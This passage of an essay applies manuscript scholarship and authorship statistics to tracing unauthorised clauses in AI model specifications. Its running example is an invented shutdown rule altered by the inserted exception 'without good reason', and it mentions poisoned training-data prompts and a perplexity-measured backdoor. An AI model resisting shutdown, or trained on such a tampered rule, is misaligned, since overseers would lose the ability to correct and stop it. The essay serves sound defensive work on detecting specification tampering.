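The program can list the readings behind every group it keeps. The language models were less reliable at citing evidence for their groups. Jurczak checked 306 pieces of evidence that eight models had cited and found that only 63% were true of every copy named, and only 41% were readings that no copy outside the group shared. An investigator could use a language model to suggest a tree but would have to check the evidence for each branch.

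These scores measure the shape of the tree, not the direction of copying. Neighbour joining got only 58.5% on a separate test of which copies were closer to the root, though it isn't designed to determine this. Shared readings cannot identify the root unless somebody decides which readings are original.

A second kind of test compares the doubts raised by a program's results with later scholarship. Jurczak analysed the variants in Theodor Mommsen's 1882 edition of the *Getica*, a history of the Goths. The program recovered Mommsen's three groups of manuscripts, but its results raised doubts about two of his decisions, on a mixed manuscript and on the top of the stemma. A later editor, who knew a manuscript that Mommsen did not, had changed the stemma at the same two points.

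None of the programs in the table solves contamination. New Testament editors, who face it constantly, use the coherence-based genealogical method, which Gerd Mink developed at the University of Münster. They start with a small stemma for each place of variation, rather than one tree for all the manuscripts. Each stemma shows which wording probably gave rise to which. Software then adds up these decisions for every pair of manuscripts. If two manuscripts differ at 100 places where the editors have decided which reading is older, and the first has the older reading at 80 of them, the first is a possible ancestor of the second. The second manuscript's older readings at the other 20 may come from another source, and the method allows a manuscript to have several ancestors.

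Critics object that the result depends on the editors' earlier judgements. The software classes a text as older because the editors have already decided that most of its readings are older. The editors can revise a decision that looks unlikely given the overall pattern, but they cannot tell from the counts alone which text is older. The approach would suit a specification that several teams have merged, since each section may have a different ancestry.

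### Signs of descent in digital copies

Copying a file normally produces no errors, so four digital copies could be identical apart from the added clause. The shared-error method would then have nothing to work with. But people also extract text from web pages and PDFs, convert it between formats and paste it into other programs, and the software often leaves marks. These artefacts can take the place of scribal errors:

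| Artefact | Example | Evidence of a common source |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding fault | "operator’s" becomes "operatorâ€™s" | Weak, because many programs make the same mistake |
| Standard page furniture | "Accept all cookies" in the middle of the text | Weak, because thousands of sites use the same words |
| Changing page furniture | "1,204 views" | Strong, because the number soon changes |
| PDF extraction fault | A page header interrupts a sentence | Shows which edition of the PDF somebody used |
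| Truncation | Two copies stop in the middle of the same word | Strong, unless both programs cut text at the same length |

An artefact shared by two copies is stronger evidence of a common source if it is rare. Suppose a fraction *f* of unrelated copies have the artefact, and copies always inherit it from their source. The probability that two copies both have it is *f* if they share a source and *f*² if they do not. Finding it in both therefore multiplies the odds of a common source by *f*/*f*² = 1/*f*. This factor is 50 for an artefact found in one copy in 50, and 100,000 for one found in one copy in 100,000.

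Investigators may multiply the figures for several artefacts only if the artefacts arose independently. A program that garbles one apostrophe will garble all the others, so forty garbled apostrophes count as one piece of evidence. Software repeats its mistakes exactly, unlike the scribes who copied manuscripts, who made mistakes more or less at random. Two developers who run the same extraction program on the same web page will therefore get the same faults, even though neither copied from the other.

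Developers' cleaning pipelines repair encoding and remove menus and cookie notices, so a copy without an artefact may still come from one that had it. Investigators should therefore look for artefacts in the earliest raw version available. Small slips in wording are more likely to survive cleaning. For example, Releasebot's copy of an OpenAI note contains the slip "logged-out use", so a third site with the same slip would probably have taken the text from Releasebot.

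The same reasoning can apply to models. *Stemma* (2026), a method for working out which language models descend from which, treats models as witnesses, questions as places in a text and the models' decisions as variants. As with manuscripts, an agreement between two models is stronger evidence that they are related if it is unlikely to have arisen independently. An identical, peculiar mistake is therefore more informative than a shared correct answer, such as the capital of France.

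Contamination is common in digital documents. A web page may combine paragraphs from several sites, and an engineer may copy one section of a system prompt from another product. Git records both parents when someone formally merges two versions of a file, but it doesn't record where pasted text came from.

Dated snapshots can narrow down when a change was made. If an archive's copy of a page from 1 March lacks a clause and its copy from 1 April has it, somebody added the clause to that page between those dates. If the archive holds 63 captures in between, the investigator can check the middle one, discard the half of the period that doesn't contain the change, and repeat. After six checks, the investigator will have found the last capture without the clause and the first one with it. This assumes that nobody added the clause, removed it and added it again.

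Both snapshots must come from the same line of descent. A clean copy captured on another site on 20 March doesn't show that the clause was added after that date, because the site may have copied the text in January and never updated it. The capture date also doesn't establish where the clause began. The clause may have come from another site that had carried it for months, so the earliest capture containing it shows only that someone had written it by that date.

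Within a developer's own pipeline, the investigator can compare the saved text from each stage. If the approved specification lacks the clause but the prompt used to generate training documents has it, the clause was added between those two stages. If the developer kept only the generated documents, errors they share may still help locate the change. Suppose 200 of them apply the false exception, and all 200 also mention an invented "Form 12" that appears nowhere in the specification. Those documents probably came from one altered prompt, and the investigator can look for the generation run that used it.

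## Judging a passage that survives in only one version

When every surviving copy contains the suspect words, the investigator has to rely on internal evidence, meaning the wording and sense of the passage itself.

Philologists treat a verdict on such evidence as a conjecture. Tarrant puts rejecting words found in every manuscript on a par with printing a guess in their place. But agreement among the manuscripts doesn't prove that the words are genuine. In *L'edizione di Richard Tarrant delle Metamorfosi di Ovidio*, a review of Tarrant's edition of Ovid, Galasso (2006) stresses that a line can be in every manuscript and still not be Ovid's.

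According to Rota (2022), in *Classics in Slices*, an editor could prove an insertion by showing either that the author could never have written such words or that the work's history shows they were not in the text the author issued. Rota thinks too little classical Latin survives for either method to give certain proof. Arguments from style are also partly circular, because an editor learns an author's style from the same text that may contain the insertion.

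### Six signs and their innocent explanations

**Broken sequence.** An insertion often interrupts an argument. In Seneca's play *Agamemnon*, Clytemestra tells her nurse that she remembers her daughter's wedding torches. The wedding was a trick to bring the girl to be sacrificed, and the nurse replies that the girl's death freed the becalmed Greek fleet. Between these remarks is a line about Achilles, the supposed bridegroom, that ends with the words "showed loyalty to a mother", but the Latin doesn't make clear who showed it. Heyworth deletes the line in *Interpolation Hunting in Senecan Tragedy, Ovid, and Horace*, and the exchange then runs smoothly. Tarrant had kept it in his commentary, explaining that Seneca had compressed his meaning too far. A break can also mean that the author digressed or that a copyist lost a sentence.

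An apparent **contradiction** doesn't prove that a line was inserted, because the reader may have misunderstood it, and authors also contradict themselves. Ovid describes Daedalus making wings from a row of feathers. In one line, Daedalus starts with the smallest feather, yet a shorter feather follows a long one. Some editors delete the line as nonsense. Galasso reports a defence based on the anatomy of wings, in which the smallest feathers are those nearest the body and the shorter one is the small feather that covers the base of each long one. He finds this the most persuasive solution so far but shares Tarrant's doubts about it.

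**Foreign vocabulary or grammar.** In most manuscripts of the *Metamorphoses*, a river's daughter gives birth under "glassy waves". A few have "glassy caves", a phrase that suits poets who wrote several decades after Ovid. Tarrant, in *Silver Threads Among the Gold* (1989), concludes that a reader who knew later poetry well rewrote the line. He warns that this sign can mislead, because Ovid influenced the later poets and may have invented a phrase that looks late. So much poetry has also been lost that nobody can be sure when a phrase first appeared. Tarrant could compare two wordings, but an editor who had only "glassy caves" would have to judge it against Ovid's general habits. The next section describes measured tests meant to make that judgment more exact.

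**Anachronism.** An anachronism is potentially the strongest sign of an insertion, because a writer cannot mention something that did not yet exist. But a copyist may have modernised one term in a genuine sentence, and authors sometimes deliberately mention events later than the story they are telling. Ovid, for example, compares a bird in the mythical past with the geese that would one day save Rome.

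**Repetition.** Someone who inserts text mid-sentence may repeat the words before the insertion to resume the sentence, and someone who adds an explanation of a line tends to reuse its words. Authors also do both, so Gervais (2020), in *An Interpolation in Claudian, De Raptv Proserpinae 2.343–7*, asks whether a repetition fits the author's habits. In Claudian's poem, the Furies drink wine with their hair, which is made of snakes. Two lines later, they stretch their snakes towards full cups. Gervais suspects the later line because Claudian's repetitions usually add a point, while this one only explains a joke. He acknowledges that judgements differ, and that another editor accepts a repetition in the same scene that he himself rejects.

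**Motive.** A motive for inserting a passage doesn't prove that someone inserted it, because the author may have had the same reason to write it. The lack of a motive is not proof that the passage is genuine either. The German scholar Tycho von Wilamowitz argued that three lines in Sophocles could not have been interpolated because they fitted neither the lines before them nor the reply. *Interpolation in Greek Tragedy, III* calls this "the most perverse principle of textual criticism ever enunciated".

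### Tarrant's three types of interpolation

Tarrant classifies interpolations by whether the reader who made them was trying to correct the text, annotate it or collaborate with its author. He avoids the language of forgery. In Heyworth's summary, interpolators "behave like philologists".

A correction fixes a real or perceived fault. Horace compares a second-rate poem to an out-of-tune band, a thick perfume and poppy seeds in bad honey at a pleasant dinner. Heyworth thinks a reader thought the comparison lacked a verb and added "offend", and that somebody then filled most of a line by saying the dinner could have gone on without these things. This is true of the perfume but does not suit the band, which nobody at the table can ignore. A correction of this kind leaves words that the sentence didn't need, followed by padding.

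Annotations are insertions that began as notes. A chorus in *Agamemnon* describes how height attracts disaster, with winds beating tall towers and lightning striking high hills. It then claims that "bigger bodies are exposed to diseases", which is a poor example, since small bodies fall ill too. Heyworth suggests that a reader may have summed up the passage as "bigger bodies are exposed", and that somebody added "to diseases" to fit the metre. Other notes are cross-references. A clumsy line near the start of one of Horace's satires reworks a line from another satire, where the words are needed. An annotation therefore tends to summarise its surroundings or make better sense somewhere else.

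An insertion can also lead copyists to change the text around it. In another poem by Claudian, a line about a many-armed giant seems to have entered the text as a comment on the words "a hundred arms". Copyists then altered two words in the neighbouring lines to repair the grammar.

A collaborator writes as a second author. Clarke (2025), in *Interpolation and/as Interpretation in the Early Manuscript Tradition of Dante's Commedia*, lists Tarrant's three main kinds of collaboration: smoothing a transition or filling a gap, extending or heightening a point, and adding weight to a conclusion. Two manuscripts of Dante's *Inferno* have three extra lines at the end of canto 23, where Dante follows Virgil out of the scene. The extra lines repeat that he followed, now in silence, and echo the opening of the canto. They also put *bruna* ("dark") at the end of a line, as Dante always does. If every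 copy had these lines, only their redundancy would make a reader suspicious.

Galasso asks where editors should stop once they accept that some interpolators were this good. In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, the god Vertumnus tries on disguises to get into the nymph Pomona's orchard, and in one line he dresses as a soldier and a fisherman. Both disguises appear in an earlier poem by Propertius that Ovid was using. Tarrant deletes the line because Pomona would never have let a soldier in, and supposes that a reader added disguises from Propertius that Ovid had left out. Galasso replies that Ovid himself could just as well have taken them from Propertius. The borrowing fits both explanations equally well, so it isn't evidence for either.

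A language model asked to tidy up a specification may well add text as Tarrant's collaborators did, since smoother transitions and stronger conclusions are common editing requests.

### The passage about Jesus in Josephus

Flavius Josephus, a Jewish historian living in Rome, completed his *Antiquities of the Jews* in 93 or 94. One paragraph (18.63–64), which scholars call the Testimonium Flavianum, is about Jesus. In William Whiston's translation, it calls him "a wise man, if it be lawful to call him a man", and later states, "He was the Christ". In this account, Jesus works wonders and wins over many Jews and Greeks. Leading men accuse him and Pilate condemns him to the cross, but he appears alive to his followers on the third day, as the prophets had foretold. The account adds that the Christians, named after him, still exist. Every Greek manuscript of Book 18 has the paragraph, but Christians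 copied these manuscripts, and none is older than the eleventh century.

The evidence is mixed. Christian copyists had an obvious motive to alter the text. The passage most clearly contradicts Josephus's own beliefs. He never became a Christian, and in an earlier book he had applied a prophecy about a world ruler from Judaea to the emperor Vespasian. Origen, a third-century Christian scholar, also wrote that Josephus did not accept Jesus as the Christ.

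The paragraph about Jesus fits awkwardly into its surroundings. Godfrey (2025), in *Josephus and Jesus, New Evidence*, lists the episodes in order: two clashes between Pilate and the Jews, then Jesus, then a scandal at a temple of Isis, then the expulsion of Jews from Rome. Josephus introduces what follows the paragraph as "another" calamity for the Jews, which would connect well with the clashes if the paragraph were not there. But the Isis scandal also interrupts the Jewish disturbances, so Josephus was not keeping strictly to one subject.

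The claim about Greeks looks like an anachronism, since Jesus attracts few Greeks in the Gospels. But Josephus could have made this mistake by assuming that the mixed churches of his own day went back to Jesus's time, while a Christian who knew the Gospels might have avoided it. The vocabulary is also disputed. The passage calls Jesus "a wise man", which Josephus also calls Solomon and which would be faint praise from a Christian. But some scholars find other expressions closer to those of Eusebius, the bishop who first quoted the paragraph in the early fourth century.

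That quotation shows the paragraph is old. As Ad Fontes' *Josephus and Jesus* points out, it rules out a medieval monk and leaves few other suspects. It still leaves more than two centuries in which somebody could have altered the text. A review of *Texts, Editors, and Readers* (2016), Tarrant's book on editing Latin, describes a similar case in Ovid. Tarrant and the reviewer both reject two lines in the *Metamorphoses*, although two writers in the 390s knew the lines and echoed one of them in their letters.

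Scholars have drawn three conclusions from this evidence:

- **Whole interpolation.** A Christian wrote the entire paragraph. This accounts for the awkward sequence and for Origen's failure to quote it, but it has to explain why a Christian described Jesus so coolly in places.
- **Partial interpolation.** Josephus wrote a neutral paragraph and a Christian added to it. Scholars usually remove the doubt about calling Jesus a man, the statement that he was the Christ and the appearance on the third day. The rest reads well, though this is weaker support than it seems. Most paragraphs survive the loss of a few separate clauses, and a text without its Christian phrases is bound to sound less Christian.
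- **No interpolation.** Josephus wrote all of it.

Until 2025 most historians accepted one of the first two views, according to Biola University's *The Earliest Non-Christian Testimony to Jesus*. Schmidt's *Josephus and Jesus* (2025) defends the third. He reads the supposedly Christian phrases as neutral or ambiguous. In his view, Josephus reports how the third-day appearance seemed to the disciples without endorsing it. For "He was the Christ", Schmidt prefers the wording in Jerome's Latin translation and a medieval Syriac chronicle, where Jesus was only believed or thought to be the Christ. Two translators are unlikely to have softened the sentence independently, although either might have done so knowing that Josephus was not a Christian. Even on this view, the Greek manuscripts have the wrong wording at the most suspicious point, though the cause is a copyist dropping a word or two, not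 someone adding a sentence.

According to Biblical Archaeology Review's *5 Questions*, Schmidt also suggests that Josephus may have had direct access to people familiar with Jesus. This would make the paragraph more valuable if it is genuine, but it is little help in deciding whether the paragraph is genuine, because a copyist could have altered what Josephus wrote even if his informants were excellent.

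Reviewers of Schmidt's book disagree sharply. Thellman (2026), in *Josephus and Jesus*, finds the case for full authenticity rather convincing and thinks Schmidt has probably overturned the near consensus. In The Gospel Coalition's *Josephus and Jesus*, a reviewer who has taught Josephus for over 20 years writes that the book "might just have changed my mind". Carrier, who has argued that Jesus probably never existed, calls it "a travesty of Christian apologetics" that mishandles evidence and logic. Reviewers' motives matter as well as copyists', since Thellman teaches at an evangelical seminary and the Gospel Coalition's reviewer teaches at a Christian college.

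The internal evidence is strongest against one sentence, "He was the Christ", and much weaker against the paragraph as a whole. An investigator should likewise assess a suspect passage phrase by phrase, because an interpolator may have altered a genuine rule instead of adding a new one.

### The hunt for interpolations in Justinian's Digest

Scholars of Roman law had an advantage over scholars of Josephus because they knew from the start that somebody had altered their text. In the sixth century, the emperor Justinian had a commission compile the Digest from jurists' works, mostly written between the first and third centuries. He told the compilers to cut what was superfluous and complete what was imperfect. They also had to remove obsolete law, such as *mancipatio*, an old ritual for transferring land, slaves and cattle.

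The wording Justinian's compilers added was law for a judge of the time, but it is an interpolation to a historian who wants to know what a third-century jurist thought. Similarly, an authorised revision of a model specification is legitimate in the current version but misleading to anyone trying to reconstruct the first.

Sorka, in *Interpolacje „Digestów” justyniańskich*, explains that medieval scholars did not look for such changes because they treated the rediscovered Digest like the Bible. French Renaissance scholars did look for them, and the search became systematic after Otto Gradenwitz published a book on interpolations in 1887. *The interpolations in the Corpus Juris Civilis of Justinian* lists the criteria investigators have used, including direct comparison, history, logic and language.

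Direct comparison needs a copy that the compilers never altered. Scholars could use the *Institutes*, a textbook by the second-century jurist Gaius that was found in the early nineteenth century. The historical criterion can also be precise. If a jurist discusses a transfer of land in terms that fit only the later law, an investigator can often tell what he must originally have written. Judgments based on logic or language depend more on the scholar's taste. Scholars would condemn a passage because its reasoning seemed unworthy of a great jurist, or because of a single word, such as the adjective *congruus* ("suitable"), which Gerhard von Beseler and Fritz Schulz rejected.

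By 1925 Otto Lenel, an early promoter of the method, was denouncing the "hunt for interpolations". According to a review of *Gradenwitz, Riccobono und die Entwicklung der Interpolationenkritik* (2019), a book of essays edited by Avenarius, Baldus and colleagues, scholars could declare any passage that bothered them an interpolation. Their theories then became impossible to refute, because they had adapted the sources to fit. A scholar who held that classical jurists never recognised a certain duty could treat every passage that mentioned it as evidence of tampering.

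Politics also influenced which method scholars chose. The Sicilian scholar Salvatore Riccobono had helped bring the hunt to Italy but turned against it, partly because it cut Roman law off from the medieval Italian commentaries, which were a source of national pride. But Pietro de Francisci, a justice minister under Mussolini, was one of the most fervent hunters. The reviewer suggests that removing supposed Christian additions from Roman law also appealed to fascists.

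Since the 1960s, largely through the work of Max Kaser, most scholars have come to think that the compilers changed less than earlier scholars had supposed. Franz Wieacker thought many of the alterations had happened gradually and almost unconsciously before Justinian's time. In those cases the hunters may have been right that a passage had changed but wrong about who changed it and when. Some scholars now think the reaction has also gone too far, and find the old verdict on *congruus* plausible again.

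The hunters' basic error was to treat a good reason to expect changes somewhere in the Digest as evidence that a particular passage had been changed. Justinian's instructions applied to the whole Digest, so they gave no reason to suspect one sentence more than another.

### Combining the signs by odds

Galasso discusses a line about the nymph Daphne's hair that Tarrant removed from the *Metamorphoses*. The line has an awkward phrase, it spoils a better description twenty lines later, and a reader could have assembled it from other lines by Ovid. Some manuscripts lack it. Galasso says that no single argument would be enough but that together they are decisive. One can use odds to check a claim like this.

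The investigator starts with the prior odds that a passage is an insertion, before considering any signs. Each sign then has a factor:

factor = P(sign | inserted) / P(sign | original)

This is how often the sign appears in inserted passages divided by how often it appears in original ones. If the signs are independent, the investigator multiplies:

final odds = prior odds × factor 1 × factor 2 × factor 3

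Suppose, using invented figures throughout, one clause in 100 is an insertion, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. A suspect clause interrupts a list (a factor of 5), its grammar doesn't match the items around it (a factor of 4), and somebody had a motive to add it (a factor of 3).

final odds = (1/99) × 5 × 4 × 3 = 60/99

The probability is 60/(60 + 99), or 38%. Three signs that each look damning leave the clause more likely to be original than not.

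The calculation gives too high a probability if the first two signs are not independent. Anyone who interrupts a list, including the author, is likely to disturb its grammar, so the second sign adds little evidence to the first. If together they multiply the odds by 8 instead of 20, the final odds are 24 to 99 and the probability falls to 20%.

Suppose a document has 1,000 clauses, 10 of which were inserted. If half of the insertions interrupt something, but only a tenth of the 990 original clauses do, then there are 5 inserted interruptions and 99 original ones. Someone who reads the whole document looking for interruptions will find about 20 original clauses for every inserted one.

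The absence of a sign also affects the odds. With these rates, a clause that interrupts nothing has a factor of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, which nearly halves the odds. A detail that is equally likely under both explanations, like the soldier's disguise, has a factor of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

The prior probability of an insertion often matters more than any sign. Gervais notes that Tarrant bracketed about 100 of the roughly 12,000 lines in the *Metamorphoses*, so a prior just under 1% would fit his judgement of that poem. If only one clause in 1,000 were an insertion, the three independent signs would raise the probability that a given clause was inserted to less than 6%. If a server log showed that an intruder had opened the file, and the investigator therefore started from a prior of 10%, the same signs would raise it to 87%. The investigator may therefore learn more from a few hours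 with the logs than from a much closer reading of the clause.

Nobody has measured these factors for model specifications. A developer could estimate some of them by asking colleagues to insert clauses into old drafts and counting how often each sign appears in the insertions and in the original text. Until someone does this, the arithmetic is mainly useful for keeping an investigator from counting one oddity twice or forgetting how rare insertions are.

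### A suspicious clause in a specification

Suppose that every surviving copy of the invented shutdown rule has the exception "without good reason". The specification has dozens of authors, and its owners revise it every few months. Several of the signs that editors use on a single poet then lose most of their force:

| Sign | Common innocent cause in a specification | Invented factor |
|---|---|---|
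| Different style | Another team wrote the sentence | 1.2 |
| Repeated wording | Authors copy standard phrases between sections | 1 |
| Newer terminology | Somebody renamed a term throughout the document | 1 |
| Motive to add it | Many employees sincerely want exceptions to strict rules | 1.5 |
| Conflict with the rule's own explanation and example | An authorised editor forgot to update them | 10 |

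Conflict deserves the most weight because the owners want the document to be consistent, however many people write it. But Zhang and colleagues traced many failures to conflicting principles in OpenAI's Model Spec, so tension between two broad principles, such as helpfulness and caution, is ordinary. A conflict between a rule and the text written to explain it is more surprising. Suppose the next sentence reads "This rule has no exceptions", and in the example below it, the assistant accepts a shutdown despite an excellent reason to continue. An authorised editor who wanted an exception would probably have changed both. These two conflicts have the same cause, so the table counts them once.

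Together the factors come to 18, which with prior odds of 1 to 99 gives a probability of 15%. That easily justifies asking the rule's owner about the exception, but it is far too low to justify accusing anyone.

Tarrant's types suggest other places to look. If the words began as a reviewer's comment, they may resemble a question or summary, and the comment may survive in an old draft. If somebody copied them from another section, they may make better sense there. An insertion may also have required changes to the text nearby, as in Claudian, and somebody may have failed to make them. An introduction that mentions "two exceptions" before a list of three is better evidence than any oddity of style, although an authorised editor can also forget to change a number.

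The comparison is even harder when the investigator has only a specification recovered from a trained model, because the model may have produced the odd wording itself.

### Why editors bracket doubtful words

An editor who decides that a passage is spurious can delete it or leave it in place between square brackets. The brackets mean that the words are in the manuscripts but the editor doesn't think the author wrote them. The editor may also note who first suspected the passage.

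Bracketing suspect words, rather than deleting them, makes a mistake easy to undo. Tarrant wrote, in a remark Galasso quotes, that an editor's decisions "can never be shown to be right". Readers can judge the bracketed words for themselves, and an editor can remove the brackets if a new manuscript is discovered. Deletion also destroys evidence. Tarrant brackets a line about Io, a girl turned into a cow, but Galasso observes that mistakes three lines later in several manuscripts make sense only if their copyists' source already contained the line. If the line were deleted, nobody could explain those mistakes or use them to work out the line's age.

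A developer can do the same with a doubtful clause by keeping it in the archived specification and recording who questioned it, on what grounds and how confident they were. A scholar who reads "[without good reason]" knows to suspend judgement, but a language model generating training examples might apply the exception, ignore it or treat the brackets as part of the rule. The developer therefore has to choose one wording for the copy that trains or instructs a model while the inquiry continues. For the shutdown rule, leaving the exception out is more cautious, because wrongly omitting it for a few weeks would probably do less harm than training a model to resist shutdown.

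## Testing short passages with statistics and language models

Whether a phrase sounds like its author is partly a matter of taste, but researchers have tried to measure this, first by counting common words and more recently with language models. Nobody designed these tests to find one fluent clause in a long document, and most work only on much longer passages or much clumsier writing.

### Counting common words

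Most statistical tests of authorship count words such as "the", "of" and "but", which people use constantly and mostly without thinking. Rarer words are easier to notice, but they depend on the subject and an imitator can copy them. John Burrows published the best-known test, Delta, in 2002. For each common word, the software works out how far a text departs from the average of a large collection:

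*z* = (*f* − *μ*)/*σ*

Here *f* is the word's frequency in the text, *μ* is its average frequency in the collection and *σ* is its standard deviation. The software then averages the differences between the disputed text *D* and a known author's text *A* over *n* common words:

Δ = (1/*n*) Σ |*z*ᵢ(*D*) − *z*ᵢ(*A*)|

It attributes the disputed text to the author with the smallest Δ.

The method needs long texts because counts vary by chance. Suppose "the" makes up 6% of one author's words and 5% of another's. In 5,000 words, they would use it about 300 and 250 times, and chance variation of about 16 either way would rarely hide the difference. In a 20-word sentence, the expected counts are 1.2 and 1. The phrase "without good reason" doesn't contain "the", so counting that word doesn't help identify the author.

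To find where a second author takes over, researchers slide a window along the text and test each position separately. A 5,000-word window that moves 100 words at a time covers words 1 to 5,000, then 101 to 5,100. Computational Stylistics' *rolling stylometry* applies this to Queen Sophia's Bible, a medieval Polish translation, to separate the work of its scribes, and to *The Inheritors*, a novel by Joseph Conrad and Ford Madox Ford. An inserted 20-word sentence would make up only 0.4% of a 5,000-word window. A shorter window would give the sentence more weight but leave too few words to count. The settings matter even for long passages. *Testing Rolling.Classify* (2020), a study of one such program, notes that the program's results vary greatly with the classification method and other choices.

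### How much text the tests need

In 2015, Maciej Eder, a specialist in these methods, tried to find the minimum length by testing samples of different sizes from texts by known authors. He put it at about 5,000 words for English, German, Polish and Hungarian novels, and about 2,500 for Latin prose. According to Computational Stylistics, the results below 3,000 words were "simply disastrous", and more than 60% of 1,000-word samples were attributed to the wrong author.

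Two years later, Eder's *Short Samples in Authorship Attribution* partly overturned this result by looking at each book separately. He took 100 English novels by 33 authors, removed one at a time, and drew random words from it. He did this 100 times at each sample size and counted how often the software picked the right author from the remaining books. For Henry James's *The Ambassadors* and many others, fewer than 2,000 words were enough to identify the author. But accuracy for John Galsworthy's *Saint's Progress* never levelled off, and the software got Robert Louis Stevenson's *Catriona* wrong at every sample size.

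An investigator with an anonymous text cannot tell in advance whether it will behave like *The Ambassadors* or like *Catriona*. Eder's partial answer is to check whether repeated samples lead to the same author, using the Simpson index:

*λ* = Σ *p*ᵢ²

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of samples that the software assigns to author *i*. The index is 1 if all the samples go to one author and 0.5 if they split evenly between two. A low value is a reason to distrust the attribution, as it would have been for *Catriona*.

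Even the lower figure of 2,000 words is about a hundred times the length of a typical sentence. Eder also drew his words from throughout each novel, whereas an inserted passage is continuous and usually about one topic.

Newer systems can work with less text. The survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* reports a German test of whether the same person wrote two texts. The best F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, rose from about 0.78 at 25 words to nearly 1 at 900. The 0.78 is modest, because a program that always answers "yes" gets 0.67 if half the pairs share an author. Identifying one author among many is harder. In *AuthBench* (2026), systems search a large multilingual collection for other texts by the same writer. On the shortest texts, the best system scored only 0.187 for finding one among its top five results, compared with 0.543 on the longest.

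All these tests also need samples of each suspect's known writing. Their accuracy also depends on the number of suspects. The survey cites a system whose accuracy fell from 91% with 10 candidate authors to 72% with 250. A specification with dozens of contributors who edit one another's sentences would be difficult to test even if the insertion ran to several pages.

### Measuring surprise

A language model can examine a passage one word at a time, without samples from any suspect. It assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and surprisal turns that probability into a score:

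surprisal = −log₂ *p*(word | context)

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A word with a probability of 1 in 8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 256 has a surprisal of 8. (Perplexity, which Souly and colleagues used to measure their backdoor, is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits.)

Suppose that an ordinary word in a document averages 3 bits and that somebody has inserted six odd words of 8 bits each. Their effect depends on how much text the investigator averages over:

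1,000-word passage: (994 × 3 + 6 × 8)/1,000 = 3.03

20-word window: (14 × 3 + 6 × 8)/20 = 4.5

Nobody would notice a rise from 3 to 3.03, but a window at 4.5 is half as high again as the average.

A long document contains so many short windows that some will look suspicious by chance. If a 20-word window moves one word at a time, a 30,000-word specification has 29,981 windows. Suppose the surprisal of single words has a standard deviation of 3 bits and that words vary independently. The average over 20 words then has a standard deviation of 3/√20, or about 0.67 bits. If these averages follow a bell curve, about 1.3% of ordinary windows will exceed 4.5 bits, which is roughly 380 false alarms. Many of these windows overlap, so the investigator would have fewer than 380 places to read. Dividing the specification into 1,500 windows that don't overlap would still produce about 19 false alarms.

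Raising the threshold to 5.7 would cut the expected number of false alarms to about one, but the test would then miss the six inserted words. Real documents probably produce more false alarms than calculated here, because names, lists and technical terms bunch together and create long stretches of high surprisal.

The six words in the example are also unusually conspicuous, whereas a careful insertion is fluent. In the invented shutdown rule, "without" might be surprising after "must not", but "good" is likely after "without", and "reason" is very likely after "without good". If their surprisals were 7, 3 and 1 bits and the other 17 words in a 20-word window averaged 3 bits, the window would average (17 × 3 + 11)/20 = 3.1 bits, well within the normal range.

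If a language model wrote the insertion, the wording may even be too predictable. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) uses this predictability to test whether a particular model wrote a passage. The test compares the passage's average surprisal with its entropy, which is the average surprisal expected if the model had generated the words. Human writing tends to have higher surprisal than this. For news and creative writing, 20 to 30 tokens were typically enough to distinguish human text from the model's. Factual answers took 50 to 100 because people and models phrase facts similarly.

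These lengths are close to that of a single inserted sentence, but longer than a three-word clause. The investigator also needs access to the model that wrote the text, or a good guess at which model it was. A positive result shows only that a model wrote the words, so if the specification's authorised editors draft with the same model, many legitimate sentences will also test positive.

### Logion and the errors of Greek scribes

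High surprisal alone is a poor sign of error, because authors use rare words on purpose. Logion, a system for finding copying errors in Greek texts, therefore checks whether a similar-looking word would fit much better. Cowen-Breen, Brooks and colleagues (2023) trained its language model on about 70 million words of premodern Greek by hiding parts of the text and having the model predict them. They then trained it further on the works of Michael Psellos, the eleventh-century Byzantine scholar whose texts they wanted to check. Unlike a model that reads from left to right, Logion uses the words on both sides of a gap.

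For each word *w*, Logion considers every word *v* that differs from it by no more than a set number of letters, and calculates:

ratio = max *p*(*v* | context) / *p*(*w* | context)

Battezzato, Graziosi and Haubold (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Greek Philology*, illustrate this with the sentence "The quick brown fox bumps over the lazy dog". If the model gives "bumps" a probability of 0.2% and "jumps" 20%, the ratio is 100. A rare but genuine word also has a low probability, but its ratio usually stays low because no similar word fits much better.

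This is a form of likelihood ratio. If all the similar words were equally likely before anyone looked at the context, it equals the probability of the context given the best alternative, divided by its probability given the word as written. An investigator can't convert it directly into the odds that a word is wrong, because Logion picks the best alternative after seeing the context, which inflates the ratio, and because the ratio doesn't account for how rarely scribes made mistakes.

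Cowen-Breen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial errors. They changed one random letter in each of 615 paragraphs, which averaged 230 words. Each change produced another word that Psellos used, so a spellchecker could not have caught it. Logion ranked the altered word first in 90.5% of the paragraphs, compared with 59.7% when the researchers ranked words by low probability alone.

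Real errors were much harder. For the volume edited by Battezzato and colleagues, two philologists checked the 500 words in one portion of Psellos's works that Logion rated most suspicious, allowing it to change one letter at a time:

| Experts' verdict | Number of flags |
|---|---|
| Real error, good correction | 91 |
| Real error, bad correction | 15 |
| Plausible | 43 |
| Uncertain | 58 |
| Nothing wrong with the text | 278 |
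| Fault in preparing the data | 15 |

The ranking was informative, since 34 of the first 50 flags were real errors with good corrections, compared with only 2 of the last 50. But many of the real errors among the first flags were words that do not exist in Greek, and the philologists compare this part of the output to a spellcheck. Most of the 91 errors were modern, made by people misreading manuscripts, mistyping or digitising the books, and only 23 came from the manuscripts.

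One of Logion's better finds concerns a deliberate change. In the only manuscript of Psellos's history of the Byzantine court, councillors praise a treaty as though it came down "from the heavenly tablets". A nineteenth-century editor changed one letter, making the treaty itself a tablet brought down from heaven, and recent editions had followed him. Logion proposed the manuscript's letter without access to the manuscript. Psellos's other mentions of heavenly tablets support the proposal, since they are almost always in the plural. The altered text was grammatical, but the change could still be detected from the author's habits. However, the change was only a single letter, and Psellos left about a million words from which to learn those habits.

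Logion cannot handle a longer insertion in the same way, because it can replace a word or part of one but cannot propose a gap or a true deletion, such as removing three words. Its suggestions also get worse as the permitted changes get larger. Two other philologists judged the first 50 flags in each of three reports. They accepted both the flag and the correction in 30 cases when Logion could change one letter, in 5 when it could change two, and in none when it could change three.

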